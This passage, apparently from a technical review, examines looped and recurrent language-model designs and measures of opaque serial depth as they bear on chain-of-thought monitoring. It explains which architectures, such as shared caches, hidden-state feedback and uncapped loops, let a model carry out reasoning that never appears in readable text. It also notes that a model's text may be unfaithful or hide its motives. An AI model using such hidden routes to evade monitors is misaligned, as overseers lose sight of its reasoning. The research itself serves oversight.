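The number of rounds that helps also depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 rounds when the prompt contained only the question. With one worked example it levelled off at around 20 rounds, and with 25 to 50 examples at 32.

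An earlier attempt to train Huginn produced a model that did not use its extra depth. The run looked healthy at first, but the model predicted text equally well with one round or 32 because it had learned to ignore the state coming in from the previous round. Geiping and colleagues fixed this by changing where the block rescales its numbers and by lowering the learning rate.

### Running past the trained count

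Ouro's training used a fixed four rounds for most of its length. Zhu and colleagues had started with eight but cut the number after the loss began to spike. They then ran the finished models for up to eight rounds. OlympiadBench and AIME in the table are sets of competition problems, and "reasoning" marks the versions that write a chain of thought:

| Rounds | 1.4B base, MMLU | 1.4B reasoning, OlympiadBench | 2.6B reasoning, OlympiadBench | 2.6B reasoning, AIME 2025 |
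|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 2.2 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 68.6 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 49.3 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 39.3 | 24.3 |

Multiple-choice scores fall by a few points beyond four rounds, but the larger reasoning model loses about half its accuracy on competition problems by the eighth round. A likely reason is that small errors can build up over the thousands of tokens in a long written solution, while a multiple-choice question needs only one prediction.

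Running fewer rounds than in training can be just as bad. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that always loops twice, produced garbled text and scored zero when Mishra and colleagues ran it with only one loop.

In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in a much smaller model. They trained a single looped layer to add four-digit numbers in four rounds, then ran it for many more. How it failed depended on where the layer rescaled its numbers. If it rescaled only the inputs to attention and the feed-forward network, each round added to the hidden state, which grew until it no longer resembled anything from training, and accuracy collapsed. If the layer also rescaled the hidden state itself, the state stayed small but settled on values that gave wrong answers.

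Drawing the loop count at random in training, as Geiping and colleagues had done, helped a good deal with the design that rescales only the inputs. The group's own method, STARS, adds a penalty that pushes the loop towards a fixed point, a state that another round leaves unchanged. If h* is the fixed point and h_t is close to it, the distance between them changes roughly as

$$h_{t+1} - h^{*} \approx J\,(h_t - h^{*})$$

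where the matrix J describes how the block responds to small changes in its input. The distance shrinks in the long run if the spectral radius of J, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. STARS estimates this number cheaply during training and penalises large values.

On the addition task, STARS kept extra rounds from reducing accuracy. On GSM8K, it reduced the decline but did not prevent it. By the eighth round, the smaller Ouro model's accuracy had fallen 20.5% from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3% with STARS. STARS also raised the peak by 4%, but the peak did not come many rounds later.

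### Settling down and settling wrongly

Once a loop reaches a fixed point, extra rounds don't change its state, so they neither hurt nor help. If the distance to the fixed point shrinks by a tenth each round, about 3% of it is left after 32 rounds. If it halves each round, less than a billionth is left, and nearly all of the change happens in the first few rounds. A loop that converges quickly may therefore behave like a fairly shallow network, even if it can run for any number of rounds.

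In Huginn, states settle faster for some tokens than for others. Geiping and colleagues ran the block 128 times and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. In their example of a harmful request, the states for the key words took longest to settle. On prompts that called for numerical reasoning, they also saw states that circled instead of settling. According to Sesodia and colleagues, Blayney and colleagues found that each layer of the block in trained loops settles on its own fixed point, so the loop repeats the same cycle through these points every round.

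A loop can also settle on a wrong answer. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, tested this with the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that isn't a language model and solves puzzles by updating a hidden state over and over. They compared its standard run with one of 6,400 steps. In the middle column below, a program checked every answer along the way and accepted any that was correct. In the last one, the network's own confidence score had to pick the answer:

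| Puzzle | Standard run | 6,400 steps, with a checker | 6,400 steps, own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | 86.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Hard mazes | 91.6 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

With the extra steps, the network solved most of the Sudoku puzzles it had missed in the standard run. On mazes, the extra steps produced no additional solutions, even with a checker to catch any that came up. Without the checker, they made the results worse because the network had more wrong answers to choose from.

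Some small models do use extra rounds for extra steps. In Chen's graph task, each point can attend only to points it is directly linked to, so information travels one link per round, and finding a twelve-link route takes at least twelve rounds. Accuracy stayed at chance until the number of rounds reached the length of the route, then became nearly perfect. Training used at most 16 rounds, but the model also succeeded with more rounds and on longer routes than it had seen. The number of rounds was still limited, because the block looks up the round number in a table of fixed length. On relationships described in ordinary text, where nothing guides the flow of information, accuracy rose gradually and levelled off lower.

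### Following a chain of links

Sesodia and colleagues (October 2026) tested more directly what each round contributes. Each prompt lists the links of a 16-point ring in shuffled order, and the model must name the point H hops from a given start, with H from 1 to 15. Going backwards is shorter when H is more than 8, so no question needs more than eight hops in sequence. The models stored between 2 and 32 layers and ran looped blocks up to 16 times, with the same loop count in training and testing. A model counted as solving the task if it reached 80% accuracy at every H.

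No model that applied eight layers or fewer solved the task. At 32 layers, a four-layer block that ran eight times solved it in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer network failed in all five. Much of this difference was due to the learning rate. At about a third of the original rate, the ordinary network solved the task in four runs out of five. Sesodia and colleagues therefore show that the loop is easier to train, but not that it can do something the ordinary network can't. The easier training fits the earlier finding that tied weights favour general procedures.

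The two kinds of network solved the task differently. In the looped model, the points along the route became readable from the hidden state one after another over successive rounds. In the ordinary network, only the starting point was readable for the first 25 layers, and then the whole route became readable between layers 26 and 30. When the researchers replaced a looped model's state partway through with the state from a run with a different starting point, its answer changed, so these intermediate results were part of the calculation.

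The number of rounds the looped models took per hop also depended on how many rounds they were trained with, and it was not always exactly one. This may help explain why extra rounds do so little for models trained with a fixed count. If training has spread a procedure over the available rounds, the procedure finishes in the last one, and the model has never been trained to do anything useful after that.

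On a ring of 32 points, where 15 hops require 15 steps, the looped model with eight rounds got as far as six hops in one training run, one hop in another and none in the third. The ordinary network never got past one hop. Both had more than enough layers to take one hop per layer.

### Depth permitted and depth used

Loop counts alone are a poor guide to depth. Huginn's 32 rounds sound like far more than Ouro's four, but Huginn's block has four layers and the larger Ouro's has 48:

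| Model | Rounds the design permits | Layers at that limit | Rounds that were useful | Layers at that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | no limit | no limit | up to about 32 | 132 |
| Ouro 2.6B reasoning | 4 as trained | 192 | about 3 | 144 |
| TaH2 1.7B | 8 | 224 | about 2.4 on average | about 66 |

The TaH2 figure comes from its compute per token, and individual tokens may use all eight rounds. Even so, the model designed without a limit uses no more layers than the one that stops at four rounds. Huginn and Ouro are somewhat deeper than GPT-3, but their depth is far below the thousands of steps that a long chain of thought can contain.

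For chain-of-thought monitoring, it is safer to plan around the depth a design permits than the depth that proves useful in tests. Useful depth depends on the training recipe, and random loop counts and penalties like the one in STARS are both attempts to increase it. Benchmarks also measure it on problems that may not need more depth. A developer who wants a firm limit can set one in the software that runs the model, even if the design has no maximum, because the loop ends when the software stops calling the block.

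## Measuring how much serial work a model can do without writing

Counting layers only roughly measures how much serial work a model can do, because a layer can contain one operation or a long sequence of them. In a new architecture, it may not even be clear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced opaque serial depth in March 2026. Because of these problems, it counts elementary operations between readable points instead of layers.

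### Counting operations

The definition treats a network as a circuit in which every wire carries one number at a fixed precision. The circuit can use two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers with an associative operation (one where the grouping doesn't matter), such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

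These gates take at most two inputs, unlike those of a threshold circuit, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up. Depth therefore grows slowly with the width of the network and the length of the text.

Many different circuits can compute the same function, and the definition takes the shallowest:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ of size } \mathrm{poly}(S)}\ \ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

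Here f_θ is the function that the network computes and S is the number of weights in the network. The limit on size rules out a table that lists the right output for every possible input. Such a table can be shallower than a very deep network, but its size grows exponentially with input length.

To measure opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all the forward passes into one large circuit, with each written token connected to the inputs of later passes. They then mark the nodes that people can read, which always include the prompt and the final output. From each readable node, they trace back through the operations that produced it, stopping on each path at the first readable node they reach. The longest stretch they find is the opaque serial depth. If written tokens count as readable, this stretch is never longer than one forward pass in an ordinary transformer, however long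 the chain of thought.

### A small network and four large ones

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Layer | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The four units of a layer work at the same time, so each layer counts only once. The first hidden layer needs no addition because each unit has a single input. Each unit in the later layers adds four products, which takes two levels of addition. The total is 9.

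The value 9 is only an upper bound. The whole network turns one number into another, and its graph consists of straight pieces, so the definition would allow a single gate to replace it, making the true minimum 1. This shortcut doesn't work for a language model, which has many inputs, but it shows how far a bound can be from the minimum.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand and also with a program that reads the model's code and adds up the operations:

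| Model | Layers | By hand | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the 1B model, 22 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the serial depth. The other four attend to the whole text, and each adds 181 at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. The input and output steps add 48. Doubling the length of the text would add 8 to the total depth. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep.

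The program overestimates depth by about 28% because it misses shortcuts. For example, it counts four levels for a sum of six products and a fifth for adding a constant, although the constant could be a seventh term in the sum at no extra depth. But the program takes seconds, while a calculation by hand can take hours.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token goes through only a few of the many feed-forward networks in a layer. Its depth came to 4,096, far below that of Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They concluded that this design probably lowers depth. But their model had 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma 3 12B, and they measured it on much shorter texts. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the same program on two Gemma 4 models and got the opposite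 order. The depth came to 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model, which has 26 billion parameters, and 13,750 for the ordinary one, which has 31 billion.

### Redwood Research's version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which nodes are readable. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, wanted a rule that a company could apply before it trains a model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a node as readable if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires the following:

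- The model learned to produce the node's outputs by imitating material that people can understand. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text.
- Nobody has since added new kinds of output. Hidden vectors fail this test, as do extra tokens with no human meaning and blends of several tokens.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its hidden states.
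- Training never sends corrections back through the token as if it were an adjustable number. This follows from the other conditions, but Sheffield and colleagues list it separately because they consider it an especially likely way to make tokens unreadable.

They call the depth between such nodes NLS depth. Normal reinforcement learning doesn't affect a node's status, even if it makes the text garbled.

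Their gates are also more powerful, because each can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. A circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the products and applying ReLU takes three levels under Google DeepMind's rules but only one under these. In Redwood Research's worked example from September 2026, the figure for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490. Figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

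For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation:

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx \text{layers}\times\big(4\lceil\log_2 \text{width}\rceil+\lceil\log_2 \text{sequence length}\rceil+17\big)$$

The width is the number of entries in a hidden state, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from six long sums that every layer does one after another:

| Step | Numbers added | Levels |
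|---|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | width | log₂ width |
| Compare a query with a key | about 128 | 7 |
| Add up the weighted values | sequence length | log₂ sequence length |
| Combine the attention heads | width | log₂ width |
| Enter the feed-forward network | width | log₂ width |
| Leave the feed-forward network | 4 × width | log₂ width + 2 |

Smaller operations add 8 more levels, which with the 7 and the 2 make 17. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, about 1% more than the detailed calculation.

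### Sixty layers run twice

The formula depends on how many layers the network applies, whether or not any of them share weights. The figures below are calculated from the formula for an imaginary model with a width of 8,192 and a sequence length of 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86.

| Network | Layers stored | Layers applied | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (60 ⊗ 1), ordinary | 60 | 60 | 5,160 |
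| (60 ⊗ 2), looped | 60 | 120 | 10,320 |
| (120 ⊗ 1), ordinary | 120 | 120 | 10,320 |

Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 separate layers. The measure therefore agrees with the unrolling argument, since the second pass needs its own gates in the circuit. Sheffield and colleagues use the same two networks to argue that a looped model can be about as deep as today's ordinary ones, though they add that developers could make it much deeper.

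Width affects depth far less than the number of rounds does. Doubling the width of the looped network to 16,384 would raise its depth by less than 5%, to 10,800, while a second round doubles the depth.

Ordinary models have been getting deeper slowly. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. If the parameter count grows as the square root of training compute, and compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year. At that rate, depth doubles in about three and a half years, while running the whole stack of layers twice doubles it immediately.

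### Huginn at three loop counts

Huginn, whose operator can choose the loop count, makes a good real example. At its width of 5,280 and training length of 4,096 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 12 + 17 = 81. The depths below are again arithmetic from Redwood's formula, not published measurements:

| Loops | Layers applied | NLS depth | Share of 17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1,620 | 10% |
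| 32 | 132 | 10,692 | 63% |
| 64 | 260 | 21,060 | 124% |

The last column uses 17,000 because Sheffield and colleagues state that no open chain-of-thought model exceeds that depth. They would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep. Huginn is well within the range of ordinary models with 32 loops, its average in training. With 64 loops it would be deeper than all the open models they considered, although it stores only eight layers.

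The formula leaves out a step at the start of each loop, when Huginn merges its current state with the output of its opening layers. This merge involves a sum of 10,560 terms, which adds about 14 levels per loop and raises the totals by roughly 4%. With it included, Huginn would pass 17,000 levels at 50 loops.

These figures also assume that each loop keeps its own cache entries. Sheffield and colleagues warn that depth grows with the number of tokens if loops at different depths share entries, as in one option that Geiping and colleagues describe.

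The measure counts every layer that runs, so a depth of 21,060 does not mean that Huginn can do useful reasoning that long. Most of Huginn's improvement on the easier tests came in the first eight loops.

### How far to trust the number

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is intractable, so every published figure is the depth of one particular circuit, which is an upper bound on the minimum depth. These bounds are still useful for monitoring, because a low one shows that a model can't do long serial work between readable points, though a high one leaves open whether it can.

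Comparing models is harder, since the calculation for one may use more shortcuts than the calculation for the other. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that a company with a secret architecture report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both in the same way and with similar effort.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also see the opposite risk, that a model that reasons in many steps might look shallow because of some strange circuit that resembles a lookup table but is small enough to be allowed. They suggest that experts could allow only natural circuits if important decisions depend on the result.

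Another problem is that some operations are serial but trivial. Twice in each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Redwood Research counts 100 levels per run, or 12,200 in total. The procedure has no learned parameters and could hardly contain any reasoning. Without it, the model's longest path would be 25% shorter.

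Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition, but says a company could justify leaving out such a step by disclosing how little arithmetic it involves, which would reveal little about the company's design. Using gates that take 256-bit numbers would also reduce each rescaling to a single operation, but the definition would then need other changes to keep small learned parts of the network from disappearing the same way. A better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation on it.

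Kimi-K3, another open Chinese model, is a less clear case. Some of its layers update a running state from token to token, which makes it deeper than a standard transformer of its size. Redwood Research finds this extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

Redwood's broader reply is that these errors are small compared with the effect of designs that no longer have a readable point at every token. This is a good answer for designs that multiply depth by hundreds or thousands, but it is less convincing for looped models, which may only double it, so that an error of 25% matters more.

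### Deciding what counts as readable

Which nodes count as readable can change the result far more than any of these errors. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of tokens at once and then revises it up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current draft and a vector for each position. Engels and colleagues get a depth of 608,016 (28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model) if those vectors count as unreadable, and 23,571 (1.1 times) if they count as readable. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the larger figure to about a third.

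Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure. When they reduced each vector to its eight most probable tokens, the model did just as well on their benchmarks. They caution that the result depends on how DiffusionGemma was built and trained, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors of later models harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the design as deep, because training never made the vectors correspond clearly to human-readable material. They also doubt that methods for reading hidden states will work as well on larger models.

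The two depth measures disagree in a similar way about models that pass on a weighted blend of possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would treat the blends as readable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged, while under Redwood's rule they are unreadable. For a model that takes 1,000 such steps, the two measures differ by a factor of about a thousand.

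Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a matter of judgement and suggest ways to test it. One is to check whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone. Another is to paraphrase the text and see whether the model still performs as well, which it shouldn't if it relied on a hidden code. Both tests require a trained model, whereas a company can apply Redwood's cruder rule while it is still deciding what to build.

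However, the number doesn't measure whether the text is faithful. Two models with the same architecture have the same depth, even if one explains its reasoning honestly and the other writes nonsense or leaves out its motives. Even readable text may not explain much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a model that revises its draft from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". Anyone can read both drafts, but neither shows why the answer changed.

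Sheffield and colleagues accept this limit. They considered requiring the text to stay legible, but feared that companies would then train their models to write reasoning that looks clean, which could make it less honest. They also considered directly measuring what models can do without writing, which is closer to the real concern. But a poor score may understate a model's ability, and fine-tuning the model to bring out that ability may teach it new skills. They recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

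## Which design changes remove the bound on hidden serial work

The bound on hidden serial work disappears if the loop count has no ceiling, or if results from late layers at one token can reach early layers at the next without becoming text. Letting the model choose the count at run time makes little difference by itself to the monitors' argument. The table compares four versions of a looped 40-layer block with no other layers before or after it. A hidden chain is a sequence of dependent layers with no written token in between.

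| Design | Longest hidden chain for one token | Longest hidden chain in a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds for every token | 80 layers | 80 layers |
| One to four rounds, chosen for each token | 160 layers | 160 layers |
| As many rounds as the model chooses | no limit | no limit |
| Four rounds, with the final hidden state passed to the next token | 160 layers | 160,000 layers |

The first two rows follow from unrolling the loop. The bound is the unrolled depth at the maximum number of rounds, regardless of the average. A model that averages 2.2 rounds per token can still run the maximum of four on the one token that requires more computation. Redwood Research therefore expects the maximum depth used in practice to be the most important figure to track.

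Without a ceiling on the loop count, the hidden serial work for even a single token has no bound. The missing ceiling causes this, rather than the model's freedom to choose the count. An operator who set the count to 10,000 for every token would get a chain of 400,000 layers without any adaptive rule.

The last design runs only four rounds per token, but each token starts from the previous token's final hidden state, so the chain of hidden computation continues from one token to the next. This contradicts the first premise of the monitors' argument, that only a written token can carry information from a late layer back to an early one. Each token also adds cache entries, which give the hidden reasoning more memory. A report on the loop count alone would omit these differences and make the design look as safe as the second.

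### A cache that several rounds share

Changes that save memory can also give a model such a route. A looped model's cache normally grows with its loop count, which Yang and colleagues say can make looped models impractical on small devices. Huginn's looped block, for example, stores about 2.7 megabytes per token at 32 rounds and 16 bits per number.

Geiping and colleagues describe an option that gives each token a fixed budget of B slots. Round i reads and writes slot i mod B, the remainder when i is divided by B. In their example the budget is 16, and round 17 overwrites what round 1 stored. Every round computes its keys and values with the same weights, so a round can use entries that another round stored. Huginn therefore needs no extra training for this option.

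Suppose the cap is 10 rounds and the budget is 5. Round 6 overwrites the entry from round 1, round 7 the entry from round 2, and so on. Once the model has finished a token, the slots hold what rounds 6 to 10 stored. When it starts the next token, round 1 looks in slot 1 for the earlier token's entry and finds the one from round 6, which already has five complete rounds of work behind it. The table follows the longest hidden chain over three tokens, counted in rounds:

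| | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Second token | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Third token | 11 | 15 | 20 |

The second token's first round builds on five rounds from the first token, so it is the sixth round in the chain. The second token's round 6 then stores a cache entry that depends on ten successive rounds, and the third token's first round reads that entry. The model writes a token after every tenth round, but the chain passes through the cache instead of the text.

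With R for the cap and N for the number of tokens, and a budget that divides the cap evenly, the longest chain is

$$R + (N-1)(R-B) \ \text{rounds}$$

For 1,000 tokens, a cap of 10 and a budget of 5, the chain is 5,005 rounds long. In Huginn, which has a four-layer block and four layers outside the loop, that would be 20,024 layers. If every round has its own slot, B equals R and the second term is zero, so the chain never exceeds ten rounds, or 44 layers, however many tokens the model generates.

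This route is available only while the model generates text token by token. When the model reads a prompt in one batch, every position goes through round 1 before any position starts round 2, so entries from later rounds don't exist yet when an early round runs. The same is true when training on whole texts.

Some ways of sharing cache entries between rounds are harmless. If a token stopped after five rounds and a later token runs for eight, the later token can use the fifth-round entry in its remaining rounds. Information then moves up through the rounds, as it normally does. But if every round always read the last entry of each earlier token, round 1 would read final results, and with a cap of ten, each token would add nine rounds to the serial chain. Geiping and colleagues describe their early-stopping option as using "the latest cache entry from every previous token", which could mean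 either rule. For monitoring, which rule is used matters far more than whether the cap is eight or ten.

Huginn also has an option to start each token's loop from the previous token's final hidden state instead of the usual random numbers. Each token then adds all of its rounds to the chain of serial work.

### Bounds for different architectures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how opaque serial depth grows in several kinds of model. L is the number of layers, D the number of entries in a hidden state, T the number of tokens, and T_cot the number of hidden "thoughts" a model has before it answers. The formulas leave out constant factors:

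| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows at most in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous latent thoughts | L × T_cot × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent opaque memory | no bound in terms of L, T and D |

In an ordinary transformer, only one forward pass counts, and the logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer. This row also covers a loop with a capped number of rounds and a separate cache for each round, where L includes every repeat.

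A recurrent layer keeps a running state and updates it at each token. A hidden path can then move right, from one token to the next, as well as up through the layers, but never down. With L layers and T tokens, it can take at most L steps up and T steps right, so 60 layers and 1,000 tokens allow at most 1,060 steps.

Even this bound is too high for the recurrent layers that developers use most, such as Mamba and DeltaNet. Mamba's updates are linear. In the simplest case they have the form

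$$s_t = a_t\, s_{t-1} + b_t$$

where s is the running state, and a and b depend on the current token. Two updates in a row give

$$s_{t+1} = (a_{t+1}a_t)\, s_{t-1} + (a_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1})$$

which has the same form as one update. A circuit can therefore combine the updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and get through 1,000 of them in ten levels. Depth counts the shallowest circuit for a function, so it doesn't matter that the software usually runs the updates one at a time. Redwood Research puts both designs among those that raise depth only moderately. A hidden state that passes from token to token is thus not enough to remove the bound. The state also has to come back in at a lower layer.

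Continuous latent thoughts remove the bound on hidden serial work. In Hao and colleagues' method, the model feeds its final hidden state back into the first layer many times before it writes anything. Each thought passes through every layer, so the length of the serial path is the number of thoughts times the number of layers. With 60 layers and 1,000 thoughts, the path has 60,000 layer steps, compared with 1,060 for recurrent layers. These steps count as hidden only if nobody can read the thoughts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open. Writing a token alongside each thought would not shorten the path, because there would still be a long route through the hidden states.

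A capped loop with a shared cache is closer to a model that uses latent thoughts than to an ordinary transformer, because its depth also grows in proportion to the number of layers times the number of tokens. However, each token adds only some of its rounds to that depth.

Hidden serial work is least limited when a model has persistent memory. If a model stores hidden vectors at the end of one conversation, it can read them in the next, work on them further and store the result. Each cycle adds hidden work, and the number of cycles does not depend on the size of the network or the length of any one text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that counting how often the model runs or writes to its memory could give a bound, but they expect it to be too high to offer any assurance. Redwood Research applies the same reasoning to groups of agents that exchange hidden states. It considers such memories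 somewhat less worrying than latent thoughts because the cycle is slower.

### Feeding the top layer back to the bottom

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, present a design that sends a hidden state back down at every token while the model writes ordinary text. Their vocabulary has 100,352 tokens, so a written token carries less than 17 bits of information to the next step, while the top layer's hidden state consists of 1,536 numbers. The full-bandwidth transformer combines the two:

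$$u_t = \big(W^{H} h_{t-1}\big)\odot \sigma\big(W^{G} e_t\big)$$

Here u_t is the input to the bottom layer, h_{t−1} is the previous top-layer state, and e_t is the vector for the token the model just wrote. W^H and W^G are learned weights, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The top-layer state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry gets through.

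With feedback, every layer, even the bottom one, can use what all 24 layers computed for every earlier token, not just what the layers below it computed.

Wang and colleagues state that the design adds no serial depth during generation, apart from constant factors, because T tokens and L layers allow about T × L layer steps in sequence with or without feedback. That is correct for total depth, but feedback lets more of that depth be hidden from someone reading the text. In a standard transformer, a path of that length has to go through the written tokens, whereas here it can go through the hidden states alone. By Redwood's formula, each forward pass of this small model is about 1,800 levels deep, so within ten tokens the hidden path would exceed 17,000 levels, more than in any open chain-of-thought model. Wang and colleagues list harder chain-of-thought monitoring among the design's drawbacks.

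They trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The table gives results after instruction tuning for the 400-billion-token version that used the most training compute. The first two columns of scores come from the same weights with feedback switched off and on, and the last from a standard transformer trained on as many tokens:

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Standard transformer |
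|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 68.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 45.4 | 49.0 | 46.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 45.7 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| MBPP, programming | 40.2 | 41.4 | 40.3 |

Feedback raised every score here and added less than 1% to the arithmetic per token. In a version with less training compute, the MATH-500 score fell from 46.0 to 45.4. The gains are modest, but they require almost no extra compute once training is over, which makes the design more attractive to developers than one that needs several rounds per token.

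Some similar designs from other groups, including one by Mozer and colleagues, feed a state from a late middle layer back to an early middle layer. Each token then adds only the layers between those two points to the hidden chain, but the chain still grows with the length of the text.

### A route that the model may not use

A bound describes the longest path in a network, but a trained model may make little use of that path. Full-bandwidth transformers offer good evidence of this. Wang and colleagues took four maths solutions with an average length of 420 tokens and tried to rebuild the cache from the written text. An exact reconstruction takes one forward pass per token, in sequence, which forms a chain of about 10,000 layers. They instead ran a few passes over all positions at once, each using the hidden states from the previous pass. Three of these passes form a chain of at most 72 layers.

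After three passes, the keys and values were within about 1.2% of the originals, and the most probable next token matched at 99.88% of positions. Further passes reduced the error to about 1.1%. Even feeding in the recorded hidden states left an error of about 1%, because of rounding. Almost everything the model computed over 420 tokens therefore fits in a chain of 72 layers, provided the tokens are given.

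The scores with and without the feedback show that it carries useful information, but it doesn't seem to carry it across many tokens. Training may be the reason. In a run with three passes, the model learns to use a hidden state only over the next two tokens, and Wang and colleagues used at most three passes. They also wanted the feedback to settle quickly, since small errors could otherwise build up over a long answer.

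The evidence from Huginn is similar. Sharing the cache with budgets of 4, 8 and 16 made no significant difference to its MT-Bench scores. When each token started from the previous token's final hidden state, the loop settled one or two rounds sooner on average. But Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's hidden state ends up on much the same path wherever it starts. If so, most of the information carried over from the previous token will have faded by the last round.

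These findings are reassuring about particular models, but they don't restore the bound. Nobody trained Huginn to use either route, and the test of the full-bandwidth transformer covers four solutions by one small model. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers could teach a model to keep intermediate results in its hidden states over hundreds of tokens. One hint of this is that Wang and colleagues' models, before instruction tuning, often wrote shorter solutions when feedback was on. The effect weakened after tuning on worked examples, but Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the models' own solutions might preserve it.

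Exact training over a long answer would be slow, however, because each token's hidden state depends on the one before. Wang and colleagues propose faster methods but haven't tested them. These methods either treat recorded hidden states as fixed or trace them back over only a few tokens. Both would limit how directly training could shape a long chain of hidden states. A better training method could remove this practical obstacle.

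### Limits that are too high to help

In practice, a software cap or the size of the context window limits every hidden chain, but the limit may be far too high to help. With a cap of 1,000 rounds, Huginn could apply 4,004 layers for a single token. By Redwood's formula, that is a depth of about 324,000, or 19 times that of the deepest open chain-of-thought models. With a cap of ten rounds and a shared cache of five slots, the hidden chain could reach nearly 82,000 layers over the 4,096 tokens of Huginn's training texts.

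A shared cache with a low cap can thus allow a much longer chain than a separate cache with a high cap. The useful comparison is between the longest hidden chain and how much serial reasoning a dangerous task requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the chain's length and show which designs get deeper as the text gets longer, but they don't establish how much depth is safe.

### Settings that an operator can change after training

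Adding separate layers to an ordinary transformer means storing and training new weights. In a looped model, the operator can add depth by increasing the number of rounds. Chen points out that extra rounds add no parameters and don't lengthen the input or output. They take more time, and whether they improve the answers depends on how the model was trained. But they don't require another training run, which could prompt a new safety review.

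A depth figure published when a model is released may therefore go out of date without any change to the weights. For this reason, Redwood Research suggests it could help to know the greatest depth a company could easily reach with good performance, as well as the maximum depth in use. The two figures are much the same for an ordinary transformer but can differ widely for a looped model.

The rule for storing cache entries is also a setting. With the same weights, Huginn can run with a separate cache slot for each round, with shared slots, or with each token starting from the previous token's final state. The length of its hidden serial chain has a fixed limit in the first configuration and grows with the text in the other two. The weights and the loop count are not enough to tell which case applies without knowing how the software handles the cache.

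Full-bandwidth feedback is harder to enable, because an ordinary model has never received hidden states as input and has to learn to use them. But it doesn't require a new model. Wang and colleagues used the standard method for the first 75% of training, then added the feedback passes to the resulting ordinary checkpoint. The two new sets of weights total about 4.7 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the model.

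## Whether the states between loops can be read

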